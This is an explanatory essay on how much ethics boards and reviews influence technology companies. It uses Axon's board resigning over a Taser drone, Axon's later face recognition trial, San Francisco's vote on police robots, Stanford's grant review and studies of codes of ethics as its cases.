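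Nine of the 12 members of Axon's ethics board resigned on 6 June. (A 2025 Associated Press report gives the number as eight, but nine people signed the statement.) The nine wrote that they had always known they could only advise, but that they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner". Axon stopped work on the drone the same day.

### What made Axon pause

The vote alone did not stop Axon. Whether the resignations did depends partly on the order of events on 6 June, and press reports differ. *Company halts plans for Taser drone* (Balsamo, 2022) reports that Axon halted the project after most of its ethics board had resigned. Futurism implies that Axon was already withdrawing the plan and the members resigned anyway.

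Balsamo's order, with the resignations before the pause, is more likely to be right. In their statement, the members don't mention a pause and complain that the company "charged ahead", which would be odd if Axon had just stopped. Friedman and colleagues also say that Axon announced the pause in light of the resignations.

The resignations weren't the only pressure on Axon. In the preceding days, Smith had answered questions about the drone on Reddit, and EFF had encouraged critics to take part. EFF later thanked both the critics and the board's members. The resignations probably caused the pause or at least brought it forward, but largely because they became news. Axon would have had much less reason to stop if nine unknown advisers had resigned over a product nobody had heard of.

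The members could speak freely about the drone only because Axon had already announced it. All nine had signed agreements not to reveal non-public information about future products. Axon had agreed to a public report on this vote, but if it had secretly developed another weapon against their advice, they could have resigned but not said exactly why. A robot maker's board that relies on publicity therefore needs a contract that lets its members publish their objections, perhaps after removing trade secrets.

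The pause also did not end the project. Friedman and colleagues report that by January 2023 Smith had said the company was talking to teachers, policymakers and the public. They saw this as an attempt to win acceptance for armed drones. In April, Axon called armed robots an "early concept" that it saw opportunities to explore. In July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. In September a spokesman told The Markup that the company was still exploring a Taser-equipped drone but had nothing for sale.

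Shareholders put little pressure on Axon to give up the idea. A charitable foundation asked them to vote to end the project, citing the former board's concerns, but only 13.67% of votes were in favour, according to PRI, an investor network that tracks such proposals.

Axon has since expanded in unarmed drones. It announced a further $1.2 billion investment in the drone maker Skydio, along with the exclusive right to sell Skydio's drones to police and other public safety agencies in the United States and Canada. SecurityInfoWatch's *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights* (2026) dates the deal to 5 November 2026. The announcement describes drones that reach an emergency before the police and show them what is happening, and it doesn't mention a weapon.

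In 2022 Axon expected to have a working proof of concept for its armed drone within about a year, but it does not appear to have put one on sale since. The ethics board's former members may deserve some of the credit, but the difficulties posed by doors and body armour could also explain the delay.

### The council that replaced the board

In September 2022 Axon set up an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* calls it independent and lists 15 members, eight in a US council and seven in a British one. They include academics, a nurse who lost her son to gun violence and two people who have been in prison. The council gives Axon advice from more people who know what it is like to be policed than the earlier board did.

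In other ways the council looks weaker. It reviews only "a limited number" of early-stage products a year. The Markup found in 2023 that an Axon executive vice president led the council and that the company had published neither the council's operating principles nor any of its reports. It also found that the old board's reports had disappeared from Axon's website. Axon later offered a year-end report for 2023. The company would not tell The Markup whether the council was advising it on the armed drone.

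Because the number of reviews is limited, it matters a great deal who chooses the products. If Axon chooses them, it can leave out the one most likely to cause an argument. A council with less power might still get more of its advice accepted, since a company may listen more readily to people who are unlikely to embarrass it. Outsiders can't check whether that happens because they can't compare the council's advice with what Axon did.

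### Face recognition returns

Axon's pause on face recognition ended in December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing the technology on Axon body cameras. Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) describes a limited feasibility trial with about 50 officers. The system looked for 7,065 people on two watch lists. The officers did not see any matches during their shifts, and other staff reviewed the results later at the station.

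Smith says the technology has become much more accurate and that Axon drew on "insights" from its new council, but he doesn't say what the council advised. Axon also admits that distance, lighting and camera angle can reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin, which was close to the old board's main concern. Friedman wants the company to publish its tests. Unless it does, nobody outside Axon can tell whether it resumed because the board's objections no longer applied or because the market had changed.

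A trial in which no officer acts on a match is still much more cautious than a product launch. It could even provide the kind of evidence the 2019 board would have wanted before any sale. Friedman told the Associated Press that a pilot is "a great idea", but he objected to the lack of transparency and public debate. Axon did not list face recognition among the features of the Axon Body 5, the body camera it announced in 2026.

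The 2019 advice therefore seems to have helped delay a field trial by about six years. During those years, a false match from Axon's cameras could not lead police to stop someone.

### Reviewers with public authority

Edmonton's trial also had public reviewers, but the police and Alberta's privacy commissioner disagreed about how much power she had over it. The commissioner received the police's privacy risk assessment on the day the trial was announced, and her office warned that it had not approved the trial. According to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*, the police replied that they had to submit the assessment but did not need her permission. A separate police commission had looked at the project that September and raised no objection. The police are due to report on the trial before taking any further action.

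Much like Axon's old board in June 2022, the commissioner was reviewing a decision that others had already made public. Having an official title does little to help a reviewer if the review can start after the machine is in use.

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's elected legislature, had clearer powers. California law requires local police to get approval from such a body for their policy on military equipment, a category that includes some robots. In November 2022 the supervisors voted eight to three to let the police use robots to kill in extreme circumstances. After a week of protests, they reversed the decision and barred such use for the time being.

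The legal power mattered here because the police, unlike Axon, could not go ahead without the board's approval. But the board's first decision was not careful. As with Axon's drone, the change came after a public outcry, so even a board with a veto may need outsiders who can see what it is about to approve.

The supervisors also changed only what the police could do with their robots, so the manufacturers did not have to alter anything. A rule like this might affect a developer indirectly by making an armed robot harder to sell, but one city is a small part of the market. A company's own board can ask for a design change that would reach every customer, if the company agrees to make it.

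### Making money depend on a review

Stanford University has tested a review with more leverage than Axon's board had. Researchers who applied to an AI grant programme could not receive the money until they had completed the university's Ethics and Society Review. They had to describe the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them. A panel of academics from several fields then discussed the statement with them. Unlike an ordinary research ethics committee, the panel looked at harm to people outside the study.

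In *Ethics and Society Review*, Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) evaluated the review's first year with surveys and interviews. All the researchers who answered said they would submit future projects to the review, and 58% felt it had influenced the design of their research. The sample was small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%.

This is encouraging, but it relies on researchers' own accounts. They could say the review had influenced them whether they had added a paragraph on privacy or abandoned a dangerous experiment. There was also no comparison group of applicants who received grants without the review, some of whom might have improved their plans anyway. A better measure would be to have independent readers compare the first and final versions of each proposal without knowing which came first.

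Researchers can also change a plan easily before the work starts, whereas a robot maker that has already paid for moulds and motors would resist changes far more. The closest equivalent for a company might be an investor or a chain of care homes that refused to pay until a review was complete. Either could ask for changes while the robot was still being designed.

### A code of ethics and the people who apply it

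Companies often start with a written code, which costs less than a board. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short stories, each with an ethical decision to make. The researchers told some participants to consider the code, compared their answers with those of a control group, and found no effect.

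The comparison group makes this a stronger design than the Stanford evaluation, but it tested a code, which is weaker than a board because a board can ask developers follow-up questions and hold up a release. The participants also judged hypothetical situations, with no manager waiting for an answer and no bonus at stake. Under real pressure, a code might matter even less, or an engineer might find it useful to cite when arguing with her manager. The experiment can't settle which, but it gives robot makers little reason to expect much from simply publishing a code.

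Interviews with ethics staff help explain why good intentions have so little effect inside companies. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) studied technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. Ethics was hard to express in the numbers those companies used to measure success, and frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships the workers depended on. People who raised concerns often took a personal risk.

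Even an outside board would need these workers to tell it what was going on. If a reorganisation moved the one engineer who knew that a care robot's fall detector was unreliable, the board might never hear of the problem.

These interviews can identify obstacles, but they can't show how much safer products would be without those obstacles. People who agree to talk about ethics work may also be more frustrated with it, or more committed to it, than their colleagues. All three studies concern software or research. Robot development might be easier to influence, because a bruised leg is more visible than a biased recommendation, or harder, because changing hardware costs more than changing code.

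### The cases nobody hears about

Axon's board is famous because it broke up publicly. Boards leave almost no public record when they persuade a company to drop a bad idea at the planning stage, or when they approve everything. Judging boards by the cases that make the news could therefore make them look more quarrelsome or more courageous than they usually are.

Published advice would make it easier to tell whether an ethics board changes what developers do. West Midlands Police, in England, has a data ethics committee that publishes its minutes and recommendations, so researchers can compare the committee's advice with what the force did next. That comparison would be much better evidence than the memories of members who resigned. However, it would cover a police force's data projects rather than a robot maker's designs, and some of the changes might have happened without the committee.

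A robot maker could get around the second problem by testing its board on smaller software updates. Suppose it releases 60 routine updates a year and sends a random half of them to the board. Before each review, the developers would record what they planned to release. If they then changed 12 of the 30 reviewed updates and only three of the others, the board would almost certainly have influenced what they released. Independent engineers would still have to judge whether the changes made the robots safer.
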